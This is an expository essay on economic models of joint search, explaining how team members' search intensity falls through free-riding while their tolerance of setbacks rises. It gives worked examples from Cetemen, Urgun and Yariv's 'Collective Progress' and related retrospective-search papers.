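# Joint search in teams: free-riding, encouragement and the choice of search effort

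## The problem of shared search, and one searcher on her own

In joint search, several people look for something valuable at the same time, each pays for her own search, and all of them can use the best thing that any of them finds. Economists analyse it with game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes also depend on what other people choose. Research partnerships are the usual example. In 1993, US government agencies and car manufacturers formed the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles to work on fuel efficiency. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler each then built its own car with the technology they had developed together.

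Sharing a search has opposite effects on how hard each team member searches and how long she continues. A member who expects others to do part of the work searches less hard than she would alone, which economists call the discouragement effect. Her colleagues' efforts also make it more worthwhile to continue, so she may search for longer than she would alone, which is called the encouragement effect. *Collective Progress* (Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv, 2021) derives both effects from a single model, and a revised version appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2023. Because each effect is a comparison with a person who searches alone, most of what follows is about her.

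### A one-shot example

Suppose that a searcher chooses her chance of success, x, at a cost of x², and that a find is worth 1. If she searches alone, her expected payoff is x − x², which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

Now let two people search independently, and let a find by either be worth 1 to each of them. Each still bears only the cost of her own effort. If the partner succeeds with chance y, a searcher's own success matters only when the partner fails, so the marginal benefit to her of raising x is 1 − y. The marginal cost is 2x, so her best choice is x = (1 − y)/2. Against a partner who stays at 1/2, she would drop to 1/4. The partner's best response to 1/4 is 3/8, the best response to that is 5/16, and the adjustments shrink until both choose 1/3, where neither wants to change. The pair then succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and each member's expected payoff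 is 5/9 − 1/9 = 4/9.

Both could do better. The sum of their payoffs is 2(x + y) − (x + y)², which is largest when x + y = 1. If they split the effort equally, each chooses 1/2, the pair succeeds three times in four, and each member expects 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. (A solo searcher also chooses 1/2, but only by a coincidence of the numbers. A find is worth twice as much to the pair as to one person, but half the time the partner has already made it.) However, if one searcher promises to choose 1/2, the other is tempted to search less. If she cuts her own chance to 1/4 while her partner keeps to 1/2, she expects 9/16 instead of 1/2.

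The pair of choices (1/3, 1/3) is an equilibrium, meaning that each member's choice is the best she can make given the other's. Equilibrium effort is below the efficient level, which maximises the sum of all members' payoffs. This is because of free-riding. Each member benefits from the other's effort without exerting it herself, so she contributes less. The two efforts are also substitutes here, meaning that one can replace the other. Efforts can instead be complementary, so that each person's work is worth more when the others work hard, and the incentive to slack may then be quite different.

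An externality is present when one person's action affects another who has no part in the decision. The example involves a payoff externality, since one member's discovery directly raises what the other receives. Much of the literature on joint experimentation deals with an information externality, in which one member's results teach the others something while each keeps her own payoff. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys such models. Typically, several players face copies of the same slot machine without knowing whether it is any good, and each watches the others' results. Free-riding occurs there too, because a player would rather learn from a neighbour's losses than from her own. The two externalities can also occur together, as in a model by Bonatti and Hörner, also covered in the survey, where the first breakthrough ends the game and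 gives every player the same payoff, while each bears her own cost of effort. The term "encouragement effect" comes from the slot-machine models, where it means, more narrowly, that a player goes on experimenting because her results may induce others to experiment later.

The one-shot example can produce only discouragement. Each member makes a single choice and the search then ends, so nobody decides how long to continue.

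### Search along a path

*Retrospective Search* (Urgun and Yariv, 2020) models one person searching over time, and Cetemen and colleagues later placed a team in the same setting. The options lie in a given order, and neighbouring options have similar values, as when a drug company raises a dose step by step or a prospector follows a vein of ore. X is the value of the latest option and M is the best value so far, and both start at zero. X follows a Brownian path, the continuous limit of a random walk. From any point, the next small movement is as likely to be up as down. The values therefore do not tend to rise over time, and the searcher gains only because she can return to the best point on the path.

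At every moment the searcher chooses a search intensity σ, and the ground she covers along the path per unit of time is σ². The square appears because a random walk needs four times as many steps to double the typical distance between its start and its end. In the 2021 team paper, σ is the "scope" of search, the breadth of outcomes that a moment's work may produce. Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2022), in the revised *Collective Progress*, prefer to interpret it as speed, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.

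While she searches, she pays a running cost c(σ) per unit of time, which rises with σ and is positive even at the lowest intensity she can choose. She chooses a time τ to stop, and then receives M. She is risk-neutral and does not discount the future, so she maximises the expected value of M at τ minus the total running cost up to then.

Search is worthwhile only if the searcher can go back to earlier finds. If she could keep only her latest result, she would never begin, because the expected value of any later result equals the value of the present one, and searching costs money.

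In the team version, all members search along the same path, at a speed that depends on all their intensities. Each pays her own running cost c_i(σ_i) and receives the value of M at the time she leaves. Cetemen and colleagues look for a Markov equilibrium, in which each member's strategy is a best response to the others' and depends only on the current state of the search: the latest result, the best result, and who is still taking part. Because strategies depend only on the current state, members cannot punish a colleague for having slacked earlier.

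### How hard she searches

The solo problem becomes simple if one replaces the continuous path with a random walk in tiny steps. Each step moves the result up or down by ε with equal probability, so it has variance ε². A searcher with intensity σ generates variance σ² per unit of time, so a step takes her ε²/σ² units of time and costs her c(σ)ε²/σ². Her choice of σ changes how long the step takes and how much it costs, but not the probability that it goes up.

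Whatever rule she has for stopping, then, she wants every step to be as cheap as possible, and she minimises

k = c(σ)/σ²,

the cost of one unit of ground. If she raises σ by one per cent, she covers two per cent more ground. The change pays as long as her running cost goes up by less than two per cent, and she has gone far enough when the two increases are equal. In symbols this is σc′(σ) = 2c(σ), or in the form that Urgun and Yariv use, 2c(σ)/c′(σ) = σ. Such a point exists in between the extremes only if cost grows slowly at low intensities and steeply at high ones. A charge merely for staying active helps to produce the slow growth, because it makes up most of the bill when σ is small. With a cost exactly proportional to σ², on the other hand, all intensities would be equally good.

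If c(σ) = exp(σ²), a unit of ground costs c(σ)/σ², which is about 3.30 when σ² = 1/2, 2.72 when σ² = 1 and 3.69 when σ² = 2. The cost is lowest at σ² = 1, so a searcher on her own chooses σ = 1.

The best intensity is constant because it depends on neither M nor X. The searcher does not speed up after a success or slow down after a run of poor results. In *Contiguous Search*, a later version of their paper, Urgun and Yariv (2024) see support for this in mineral exploration, where standard practice since the 1950s has been to set the speed and depth of sampling in advance. They also mention research on clinical trials that favours the same number of patients at each dose. Both practices fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because a fixed protocol is also easier to supervise and equal samples are easier to compare.

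### When she stops

Each time the searcher sets a new record, she is in the same position as at the outset, except that she now has M in hand. If starting was worthwhile, so is continuing, and only a fall in her results can make her stop. Once her latest result is below the record by some gap z, she has to spend effort recovering that gap before she can gain anything, and she may never recover it. If the gap exceeds a critical size, called the drawdown d, she does better to take M and leave.

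The critical gap is the same at every level of M. Adding 10 to every value on the path and to the record does not change the possible gains and costs of further search, so the decision must stay the same. This argument assumes that the searcher values each extra unit of M equally. Urgun and Yariv show that the more a risk-averse searcher has already found, the smaller the fall she will tolerate.

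To find d, let v(z) be the value, beyond M, of the option to keep searching when the gap is z. Three facts determine v.

First, between the record and the stopping point, v(z) is the average of v(z + ε) and v(z − ε), minus the cost kε² of one step. So v has a constant second derivative of 2k there, which makes it a parabola.

At the stopping point, both v and its slope are zero. If the slope were not zero, the searcher would gain by moving the stopping point a little. Hence v(z) = k(d − z)². Cetemen, Urgun and Yariv (2022), in *Supplementary Material for "Collective Progress"*, use this expression for the value of continuing to search alone after a partner has left.

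Last, consider a searcher standing at a record. One step up earns her ε and leaves her at a record again, while one step down puts her at a gap of ε. For v(0) to equal the average of those two outcomes, less a step's cost that is negligible beside ε, v must fall at a rate of exactly 1 as the gap opens. The parabola falls there at a rate of 2kd. So 2kd = 1, and

d = 1/(2k) = σ²/(2c(σ)).

A searcher on her own quits when her latest result falls more than a distance d below her record. The lower the cost of searching, the larger d is. What she has already spent and how long she has searched don't affect it. The lowest result she will accept does rise with her record, though. With d = 0.184, she continues after a result of 0.1 if her record is 0.15, but quits if it is 0.3. This is the reverse of what happens when options are independent of each other, where a searcher stops after a good enough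 draw.

The rule depends on what the searcher believes about the path. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, apply the same model to entrepreneurs who wrongly believe that their own path drifts upward at rate μ. Leaving aside the concern for rank that their model includes, such an entrepreneur stops at a fall of σ² ln(c/(c − μ))/(2μ), which approaches σ²/(2c) as μ shrinks to zero. If she believes the drift is half her running cost, she tolerates a fall about 39 per cent larger than if she believed there was no drift.

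### What she finds, and what it costs her

When the searcher stops, X is exactly d below M. A Brownian path without drift is a fair game, so X at stopping averages zero over all possible searches. M must therefore average d, so her expected find equals the drop below M that she tolerates before stopping.

Finds vary widely around that average. Whatever the current record, the chance that results fall d below it before rising a small amount Δ above it is about Δ/d. The final find therefore has an exponential distribution, as a lemma by Howes and colleagues implies, and the probability that it is at least m is exp(−m/d). About 63 per cent of searches end with less than the average find, and about 14 per cent end with more than twice the average.

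For a driftless path, the expected square of X at the stopping time equals σ² times the expected duration of the search. X at stopping is M − d, which averages zero, so its expected square is the variance of M. M is exponential with mean d, so its variance is d². The search therefore lasts d²/σ² on average, and its total running cost averages kd².

For any drawdown d, best or not, the expected payoff is

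d − kd².

At d = 1/(2k) the second term is half the first, so the searcher's expected cost is half of what she expects to find, and her expected payoff is d/2, which equals σ²/(4c(σ)). Urgun and Yariv compare her choice to that of a firm with quadratic costs that sells at a price of 1, with d as the quantity. If she tolerates a fall of 2d instead of d, her expected find doubles but her expected cost quadruples, so her expected payoff is zero.

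If c(σ) = exp(σ²), then σ = 1 and d = 1/(2e) ≈ 0.184. The expected search time is 0.034, and the expected total running cost and expected payoff are both 0.092.

The stopping rule itself accounts for a good part of this. A searcher who keeps σ constant and stops at a fixed time t, whatever she has seen, expects a best find of σ√(2t/π). If she searches for 0.034 units of time, the average for the searcher who follows the stopping rule, she expects about 0.147 instead of 0.184, for the same cost. The searcher who follows the rule does better because she quits when the record is out of reach and spends the time she saves on searches that are going well.

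Urgun and Yariv vary the example by taking costs of the form exp(σ^γ), where a higher γ makes high intensities more expensive and low ones cheaper. Their formulas, which also cover the plain exponential, give these values:

| Running cost | Intensity σ | Drawdown and expected find d | Expected time | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(σ) | 2 | 0.271 | 0.018 | 0.135 |
| exp(σ²) | 1 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.092 |
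| exp(σ⁴) | 0.841 | 0.214 | 0.065 | 0.107 |

As γ rises, intensity falls and search time increases, but the payoff first drops and then recovers. The payoff is lowest at γ = 2 because every cost function in the family equals e at σ = 1, so a searcher who faces any of them can choose σ = 1, as in the middle row, and secure 0.092. When γ = 2 this is the best she can do, but for every other γ a different intensity is better. A steeper cost curve can thus make a searcher slower, more persistent and better off, so neither effort nor duration is a reliable measure of how well a search is going.

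Urgun and Yariv go too far when they infer from the fair-game property that the length of a search does not predict its expected find. X averages zero over all searches, but not necessarily over searches of a particular length. A search can end almost at once only if results drop by d almost immediately, so its best find is close to zero. The expected length of a search that ends with a find of m is (d² + 2dm)/(3σ²), which increases with m, so longer searches tend to have larger finds. The averages for find, time and payoff do not depend on the mistaken inference.

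### Discounting

Urgun and Yariv (2025) let the searcher discount the future in the version of *Contiguous Search* published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. They conclude that her speed is then U-shaped, highest when she is about to set a new record or give up, and lowest halfway between. In the 2024 text, the best intensity satisfies (2c(σ)/c′(σ))·D = σ, where D is the average discount factor over the time a standard Brownian path takes to reach either the record or the stopping point. At both ends D is 1, so she searches at her undiscounted speed. In the middle, both points are some way off, so what happens at them counts for less and she slows down to save on immediate costs. In this model, more impatient people search more slowly and also give up after smaller falls.

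The result is hard to reconcile with a standard argument from dynamic programming. A searcher who discounts at rate r pays c(σ) per unit of time and loses a further rV because her gains are delayed, where V is the value of her search. She should therefore minimise (c(σ) + rV)/σ², which means searching more intensely than she would without discounting, and increasing the intensity as her results improve. Cetemen and colleagues avoid the issue because nobody in their model discounts and the running cost is the only cost of time. They compare each team member with the lone searcher whose σ and d are constant.

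## Why each member searches less intensely in a team

A lone searcher chooses the intensity at which a unit of ground costs her least. She does the same in a team, except that her colleagues now help to cover the ground while she still pays the whole of her own running cost. If the members' intensities add up to S, the team covers S² of ground per unit of time, and each unit costs member i

k_i = c_i(σ_i)/S².

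She minimises this by choosing σ_i, and she takes her colleagues' intensities as given.

### The member's choice

Suppose she raises σ_i by a small amount δ. Her running cost goes up by c_i′(σ_i)δ, and the team covers about 2Sδ more ground per unit of time. She would otherwise have to pay for that ground later, at k_i per unit, so she saves 2Sδk_i, which equals 2c_i(σ_i)δ/S. It pays her to search harder until the saving no longer exceeds the extra cost, and at that point

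2c_i(σ_i)/c_i′(σ_i) = S.

If she is alone, S equals σ_i and the condition is the same as in the solo problem. In equilibrium, the condition holds for every member at once, except those already at their lowest or highest possible intensity. Cetemen and colleagues derive it from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the standard equation for finding the best decision at each moment of a continuous process.

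A member searches less intensely when her colleagues search more, which is called the discouragement effect. Nobody in the model discounts the future, so her only reason to hurry is that she bears a search cost for as long as the search lasts, and her colleagues are already making it shorter. The ground covered grows with the square of S, so if S doubles, the same extra effort from her covers twice as much additional ground. But each unit of that ground would have cost her only a quarter as much, because the team now covers ground four times as fast, so the extra effort saves her half as much as before.

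With the running cost exp(σ²) used earlier, 2c/c′ is 1/σ, so a member whose colleagues contribute R in total chooses σ to satisfy 1/σ = R + σ. With no colleagues, she chooses σ = 1. If a partner joins and searches at 1, her best response drops to 0.62. The partner's best response to 0.62 is 0.74, her best response to that is 0.70, and the two eventually settle at 0.71 each.

Each member's cost per unit of ground is then 0.82, compared with 2.72 alone. It would be only 0.68 if both kept their search intensity at 1, but neither can count on the other to do so. A member who drops to 0.62 while her partner stays at 1 lowers her own cost to 0.56 and raises her partner's to 1.04.

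Multiplying a member's search cost by the same factor at every intensity does not change the intensity she chooses. If one partner's running cost is 10exp(σ²) and the other's is exp(σ²), both still choose an intensity of 0.71. Extra effort costs the first partner ten times as much, but so does each moment of search.

### Why discoveries do not change her effort

Neither the latest result nor the best result appears in the condition. As with a lone searcher, intensity affects how soon the path reaches a new record or falls far enough for somebody to leave, but not which of these happens first. A member can only shorten the wait, and the best way to do that depends on her own costs and her colleagues' intensities. (The moments when the path stands exactly at its record take up no time in total, so they make no difference.)

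The argument also covers a member who expects to keep searching after a colleague leaves. Cetemen and colleagues treat her separately in their proof, because a departure ends the search for the member who leaves but only changes it for the one who stays. They derive the same condition for both.

Her intensity therefore changes only when the team's membership does, so a colleague's departure should affect how hard she works, but a breakthrough or a run of disappointments should not. This complicates studies that compare a project's average speed with its results, because the average may combine a fast period when the team was large with a slow one when it was small. Cetemen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such studies of product development have been inconclusive, though they do not test the idea.

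### Larger teams

How team size affects effort depends on the ratio c′/c, the proportional rate at which running cost grows with intensity σ. If the rate is 0.5, raising σ by 0.01 adds about half a per cent to the cost. A cost function is log-convex, meaning its logarithm is convex, when this rate never falls as intensity rises. This is stricter than ordinary convexity, which only requires that the absolute rate, c′, never falls. The proportional rate is 2σ for exp(σ²), so it rises with intensity, and always 1 for exp(σ), which is therefore a borderline case.

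If a member's cost function is strictly log-convex, the ratio 2c_i/c_i′ falls as she searches harder. Cetemen and colleagues use this to prove that when someone joins a team, total intensity rises but each existing member's intensity falls.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose total search intensity, S, fell or stayed the same when a newcomer joined. Each existing member sets 2c_i/c_i′ equal to S, so her ratio would be no higher than before, and by log-convexity she would search at least as hard. But if every existing member searches at least as hard and the newcomer adds some effort of her own, S must rise, which contradicts the assumption. So S rises when a newcomer joins. Each existing member's ratio rises with it, and by log-convexity her intensity falls.

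Each member of a team therefore searches less intensely than she would alone. With N identical members and costs of exp(σ²), where σ is a member's search intensity, the condition is 1/σ = Nσ. Each member chooses 1/√N, for a total of √N, whereas alone each would choose 1, for a total of N.

| Team size | Individual intensity | Total intensity | Ground covered per unit of time | Each member's running cost | Her cost per unit of ground |
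|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 1.28 | 0.32 |

Four people who each brought their solo intensity to the shared search would reach a total of 4, twice what they choose in equilibrium.

The result requires efforts to be substitutes. Adding intensities together makes them perfect substitutes, but Cetemen and colleagues also prove the result for a family of cases in which efforts are imperfect substitutes. If efforts are complements, a member's intensity may rise or fall when the team changes. A colleague's effort must also add to the team's speed. Suppose instead that the team proceeds at the average of its members' intensities, perhaps because larger groups are harder to coordinate. Each member's condition is the same as before, so four members would still choose 0.50 each, but the team's intensity would also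 be 0.50, half that of one person working alone.

The equilibrium must also be interior, meaning that nobody is at the limit of what she can choose. The model sets a minimum intensity for anyone who remains active. If that minimum is 0.25 in the example, members of a team of 16 choose exactly 0.25. In a larger team, members would like to search less but cannot, so each still contributes 0.25 and individual effort no longer declines with team size. A team of 25 then has a total intensity of 6.25 instead of 5.

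At any interior optimum, a member searches less when her colleagues search more, whether or not the running cost is log-convex. Log-convexity limits her reduction to no more than their increase. Without it, a pair can search slightly less intensely in total than one of them would alone. The running cost 1 + σ^2.5, for instance, is convex everywhere but log-convex only up to an intensity of about 1.18. A lone searcher with this cost chooses 1.74, while two choose 0.85 each, for a total of 1.70.

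When the conditions do hold, the remaining members of a shrinking team search harder after each departure, but not by enough to replace the person who left. In the example, the time needed to cover a unit of ground rises from 0.25 with four members to 0.5 with two and 1 with one. Cetemen and colleagues connect this slowdown with the finding by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) that research productivity has fallen sharply. But Bloom and colleagues also found that research effort had grown, whereas progress in the model slows because total effort falls, so the comparison is loose.

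### Exponential costs and complete crowding out

If the running cost is exp(σ), then c′ = c and the ratio 2c/c′ equals 2 at every intensity. Each member therefore wants the team's total intensity to be 2, whatever her own share. If her colleagues raise their combined intensity from 0.5 to 1.5, she cuts hers from 1.5 to 0.5, so their effort crowds out hers one for one. With exp(σ²), the crowding out is only partial. A lone searcher who receives a little help cuts her own effort by about half the amount of that help.

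Adding people to a team with exponential costs doesn't make it search faster, at least until the members' minimum intensities alone add up to more than 2. The members gain because they share the work. A lone searcher incurs a cost of e², or 7.39, per unit of time to search at intensity 2, while two people who each search at intensity 1 incur 2.72 each and reach the same total intensity.

However, the members need not divide the total intensity equally. A division of 1.5 and 0.5 is also an equilibrium, because the total is still 2 and neither member can reduce her cost per unit of ground by changing her own intensity. So is every other division that adds up to 2 and respects the limits on each member's intensity. The team is equally fast in all of these equilibria, but the members are not indifferent between them because their costs differ. With 1.5 and 0.5, their costs per unit of time are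 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 6.13, compared with 5.44 under equal division.

### Multiple equilibria and "regularity"

Having many equilibria creates a coordination problem, since each member's best choice depends on which division of effort the others expect. It also undermines the conclusion that intensities are constant. Two members with exponential costs could settle into a pattern where one searches at 1.5 when the latest result is near the record and at 0.5 when it is far below, while her partner does the reverse. Each member's effort then varies with the results, but neither has a reason to deviate because the total is always 2.

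In the 2021 version of *Collective Progress*, Cetemen and colleagues tried to rule out such switching with a theorem from control theory, which implies that equilibrium intensities vary continuously. This works if the equilibria are separate points, because switching would then require a jump. With exponential costs, the equilibria form an unbroken range, so members can move along it gradually.

In the 2022 version, Cetemen and colleagues instead derive constant intensities for environments they call regular, in which the Jacobian of the members' conditions is non-singular. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each member's condition changes with each member's intensity. If it is singular, the members can adjust their intensities slightly in some combination, for example one up by 0.01 and the other down by 0.01, and all the conditions still hold to a first approximation.

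For two members whose intensities add up, let a_i be the rate at which 2c_i/c_i′ falls as σ_i rises. The Jacobian is non-singular when its determinant,

a_1a_2 + a_1 + a_2,

is not zero. With costs of exp(σ²), both rates are 2 in equilibrium and the determinant is 8. With exp(σ) both rates are zero, and so is the determinant. It is enough for one of the two members to have strictly log-convex costs. If one has a cost of exp(σ) and the other exp(σ²), the first member's condition fixes the total at 2, the second therefore chooses 0.5, and the first supplies the remaining 1.5.

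A non-singular Jacobian rules out other equilibria nearby, but not further away. When intensities add up and all costs are strictly log-convex, there is no other equilibrium at all. Each member's condition determines her intensity for any given total intensity S, and her intensity is lower when S is higher. The sum of the members' intensities therefore falls as S rises, so it can equal S for at most one value of S.

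Log-convex costs guarantee a unique interior solution only if they are strictly log-convex. Cetemen and colleagues omitted "strictly" in 2021, and their main example of a three-member team used exponential costs, which are log-convex but not strictly so. In the supplement to the revised paper, they acknowledge that the example is not regular and select the equilibrium in which all three members search equally hard. This is a natural choice, but the members' incentives do not lead them to it.

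One could also assume that a team settles on its fastest equilibrium, or on a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one member without being worse for another. The supplement has an example meant to show that neither rule always leaves a single equilibrium. The example is flawed, because in one of its two supposed equilibria a member searches at her highest intensity when she would gain by searching less.

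The pair with exponential costs shows that the conclusion is still correct. Every division of the work is equally fast. Shifting a little work away from an equal division helps the member who then does less and hurts the other, so the Pareto rule still leaves a range of possibilities. It excludes only divisions in which one member supplies more than about 1.2 of the total of 2. Her costs are then so high that she gives up early, and the shorter search hurts her partner more than doing less of the work helps.

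## Why the team keeps searching for longer

Free-riding makes each member of a team search less intensely, but she still benefits from having colleagues. With the running cost exp(σ²), a unit of ground costs a member of a pair 0.82, compared with 2.72 for someone searching alone. Because of this lower cost, she keeps searching after setbacks that would have made her quit if she were alone.

In the introduction to their 2021 version, Cetemen and colleagues attribute the discouragement effect to "standard free-riding motives" and write that the encouragement effect "leads team members to search for longer than they would have on their own". The introduction to the 2022 version still includes these results but no longer uses either name for them.

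### The team's stopping rule

A lone searcher who pays k per unit of ground stops when her latest result is 1/(2k) below her record. That rule follows from three facts: the path is as likely to rise as to fall, every unit of ground costs her the same, and she receives the record when she leaves. All three also hold for a team member for as long as the team's membership stays the same. Her cost per unit of ground is c_i(σ_i)/S², so if she expects her colleagues to stay at least as long as she does, her drawdown is

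d_i = S²/(2c_i(σ_i)).

The whole team's intensity appears in the numerator, but only her own running cost appears in the denominator.

The members all watch the same path, so they always see the same gap between the best result and the latest one. As the gap widens, it reaches the smallest d_i first, so the member with that drawdown stops first. Since S is the same for everyone, she is the member with the highest running cost at her chosen intensity.

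Her colleagues worked out their own drawdowns on the assumption that nobody would leave before them, which turns out to be wrong. Could one of them, knowing that somebody will leave at a fall of d_1, want to leave even sooner? Suppose that the gap is now z, which is smaller than d_1, and that member j considers staying until it reaches d_1 and then leaving as well. The value of this plan, beyond the record she already has, is again a parabola. It has second derivative 2k_j, where k_j is her cost per unit of ground, and it falls at a rate of 1 at the record and reaches zero at d_1. It therefore equals

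(d_1 − z)(1 − k_j(d_1 + z)).

Both factors are positive because d_1 + z < 2d_j = 1/k_j, so she gains by staying at least until the first member leaves. Whether she stays longer depends on her costs in the smaller team. Identical members all leave at the same time.

### Why the drawdown is larger in a team

When efforts add up, no member tolerates a smaller fall in a team than she would alone. Let σ* be the intensity that she would choose alone, and let R be her colleagues' combined intensity. If she kept σ* in the team, a unit of ground would cost her

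c_i(σ*)/(σ* + R)²,

which is less than the c_i(σ*)/σ*² that she pays alone. The intensity she actually chooses in the team costs her no more than this, since she chooses it to minimise her cost per unit of ground. Her drawdown is one half divided by that cost, so it must be larger than her solo drawdown.

The proof requires that colleagues' efforts add to a member's own, but it doesn't require log-convex costs or identical members. In the earlier example, where a team of four proceeds at the average of its members' intensities, a member who expected the other three to stay would tolerate a fall of only 0.097, about half of what she would tolerate alone.

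Log-convexity matters when comparing teams. If costs are strictly log-convex and a member leaves, total intensity falls, while each remaining member searches harder and incurs a higher running cost. Both changes reduce S²/(2c_i), so each departure makes the remaining members less tolerant of setbacks and can lead to further departures.

### Better off despite free-riding

The same copying argument shows that everyone is better off in the team. A member can always search at her solo intensity and stop at her solo drawdown. She expects the same find as she would alone, because the drawdown alone determines the distribution of finds. But her colleagues' efforts end her search sooner, so she puts in less effort. If they all leave before she does, she continues as she would have alone and has still saved some effort. Cetemen and colleagues state in a footnote that welfare is therefore always higher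 in a team, although "always" is too strong for teams whose members slow each other down.

In the example, a lone searcher expects a payoff of 0.092. If she joins a partner who searches at intensity 0.71 and changes nothing about her own behaviour, her payoff rises to 0.152. If she also adjusts her drawdown to the lower cost, raising it from 0.184 to 0.536 while keeping her intensity at 1, her payoff rises to 0.268. If she then cuts her intensity to 0.71, she reaches the equilibrium payoff of 0.303. Most of her gain comes from her partner's work and her own greater persistence, and relatively little from searching less hard.

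Suppose the members are identical and have a running cost of exp(σ²). In a team of N, each member searches with intensity 1/√N and total intensity is √N, so the drawdown is N/(2exp(1/N)).

| Team size | Drawdown and expected find d | Expected ground covered | Expected time | Each member's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.303 |
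| 4 | 1.558 | 2.426 | 0.607 | 0.779 |

The payoff is d/2, as it is for a lone searcher, because the expected total running cost is again half of the expected find. For a member of a pair, the expected running cost over the whole search is 0.303, more than three times what it would be if she searched alone. She searches at 71 per cent of her solo intensity, but for more than five times as long. "Free-riding" therefore refers only to her lower effort at any given moment, since she contributes more over the life of the project than she would alone.

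The gains are less equal when members differ. In one example from the previous section, one partner's running cost is 10exp(σ²) and the other's is exp(σ²). Both search at 0.71, but their drawdowns are 0.061 and 0.607, so the high-cost partner leaves after a small setback. The other then continues alone until the gap reaches 0.184. The partnership raises the high-cost partner's expected payoff from 0.009 to 0.030 and the low-cost partner's from 0.092 to 0.099. The low-cost partner benefits only from the short period before the other leaves.

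The model doesn't let a member keep searching alone after she leaves the team, but she wouldn't want to, because the gap at which she leaves, d_i, is larger than the gap at which she would have given up alone. Cetemen and colleagues add that, with log-convex costs, members who leave together have no reason to form a smaller team either.

### Two meanings of "longer"

A team can search for longer in the sense that it tolerates a larger setback, or in the sense that it takes more time. The drawdown measures the first. The second also depends on how fast the team moves. With identical members, the search covers d² of ground on average and S² per unit of time, so its expected duration is d²/S². Substituting the formula for d gives

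expected time = d/(2c),

where c is one member's running cost per unit of time.

In the example, the pair searches for longer in both senses. It covers ground twice as fast as a lone searcher, but it covers almost eleven times as much, so it takes more than five times as long. If the pair stopped at the solo drawdown of 0.184, it would take half as long as a lone searcher.

The same happens whenever identical members pool their efforts and each chooses her own intensity. Each has a larger d than she would searching alone and a running cost that is no higher, so the expected time must rise. Free-riding adds to the increase, because members who work less hard have a lower running cost and take longer to do the same amount of searching.

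But a team that tolerates larger setbacks does not always search for longer. If both members of the pair worked harder, keeping their intensity at 1, each would tolerate a fall of 0.736 instead of 0.607, yet the search would take about a quarter less time on average (0.135 units instead of 0.184). A partnership that has lasted for years may therefore be very tolerant of setbacks, or it may be searching slowly.

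Information about results helps to separate the two. Cetemen and colleagues suggest estimating costs from when members leave and the value of what they take with them. For identical members, the average find equals d, and dividing it by twice the average duration gives each member's running cost. In the pair's case, 0.607/(2 × 0.184) is 1.65, which matches exp(1/2). Dividing the square of the average find by the average duration gives S², here 2. These averages would require data on many similar teams because finds vary so much from one search to the next, and the method also assumes that finds and costs are in the same units.

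### Why poor results end the search

Like a lone searcher, a team member stops only after the results fall. In many other search models, only good results make people stop, usually because those models treat the options as independent, as in the classic work of McCall (1970) and Mortensen (1970).

*Constrained Retrospective Search* (Urgun and Yariv, 2021) compares the two cases for a lone searcher. When her options are independent draws from a normal distribution, she should continue until a draw exceeds the threshold at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost. If the distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and each draw costs 0.1, the threshold is about 0.90. She should continue after a draw of −3, because the next draw is still just as likely to exceed 0.90. After a draw of 1.5 she should stop, because she is unlikely to improve on it by enough to justify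 the cost of another draw.

On a path, a fall to −3 is a reason to stop, because the searcher must recover what she lost before she can gain anything, whereas a new record is the best place to continue from.

Urgun and Yariv conclude that she would do better not to search at all than to hold out for any positive target. Suppose that she starts at zero and stops either when she reaches a target s or when she falls to −D. The ground she expects to cover is s × D. If she refuses to stop before reaching the target, however far she falls, there is no limit on D. A path without drift eventually reaches any target, but the expected ground, and therefore the expected cost of the search, is infinite.

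Colleagues don't change this, because they lower the cost of each unit of ground but the cost of searching an infinite amount is still infinite. The encouragement effect therefore makes members accept a larger fall before they stop, but it never makes them determined to continue until they succeed.

The contrast gives a way to test which model fits a real team. If the team's discoveries build on each other, as the model assumes, members should leave after disappointments and never immediately after a breakthrough, but if its trials are unrelated, a breakthrough should end the collaboration. In their supplement, Cetemen and colleagues sketch a two-member team with unrelated trials, in which a sufficiently good draw makes both members leave at once.

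### Stopping only because others stop

The formula for d_i assumes that a member expects her colleagues to stay as long as she does. If she expects them to leave earlier, the team can break up too soon because of those expectations alone.

In the earlier example of a pair with costs of exp(σ²), each member would like the search to continue until the gap reaches 0.607. But suppose each expects the other to leave at a gap of 0.4. Once her partner leaves, the remaining member leaves at once too, because alone she tolerates a gap of only 0.184. She has no reason to leave before 0.4 either. Leaving at 0.4 is therefore a best response for both, and each expects a payoff of 0.268 instead of 0.303.

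The same reasoning applies to any common drawdown from 0.184 to 0.607. Below 0.184, a member whose partner left would prefer to continue alone. At 0.184 the encouragement effect disappears, because the pair tolerates no larger a fall than a lone searcher. Each member still expects 0.156, compared with 0.092 alone, because the two share the work. If both stop at 0.2, the pair searches "longer" only in the sense that it tolerates a slightly larger fall than a lone searcher. Its expected search time is shorter, at 0.020 instead of 0.034.

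Cetemen and colleagues rule out such equilibria by requiring stopping rules to be weakly undominated. A rule is weakly dominated if some other rule never does worse, whatever the other members do, and sometimes does better. For example, a plan to stay until 0.607 unless the partner leaves first weakly dominates a plan to leave at 0.4. The two plans give the same result if the partner leaves at 0.4 or earlier, but the plan to stay is better if the partner is willing to accept a larger fall. A member therefore loses nothing by being ready to stay, and if both reason this way, the pair continues until 0.607.

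This argument depends on the member being able to leave the instant her partner does, at no cost. If she had to give notice, or pay her running cost even briefly while she wound up her work, staying until 0.607 would leave her slightly worse off whenever her partner left at 0.4, and the early equilibrium would pass the test.

Cetemen and colleagues consider a penalty for finishing second, as when the first firm to market captures the best customers. They find that the penalty doesn't affect the time at which the first member leaves. But in this extension, a member who leaves at the same instant as her partner counts as joint first and pays no penalty, so this result also relies on an immediate response.

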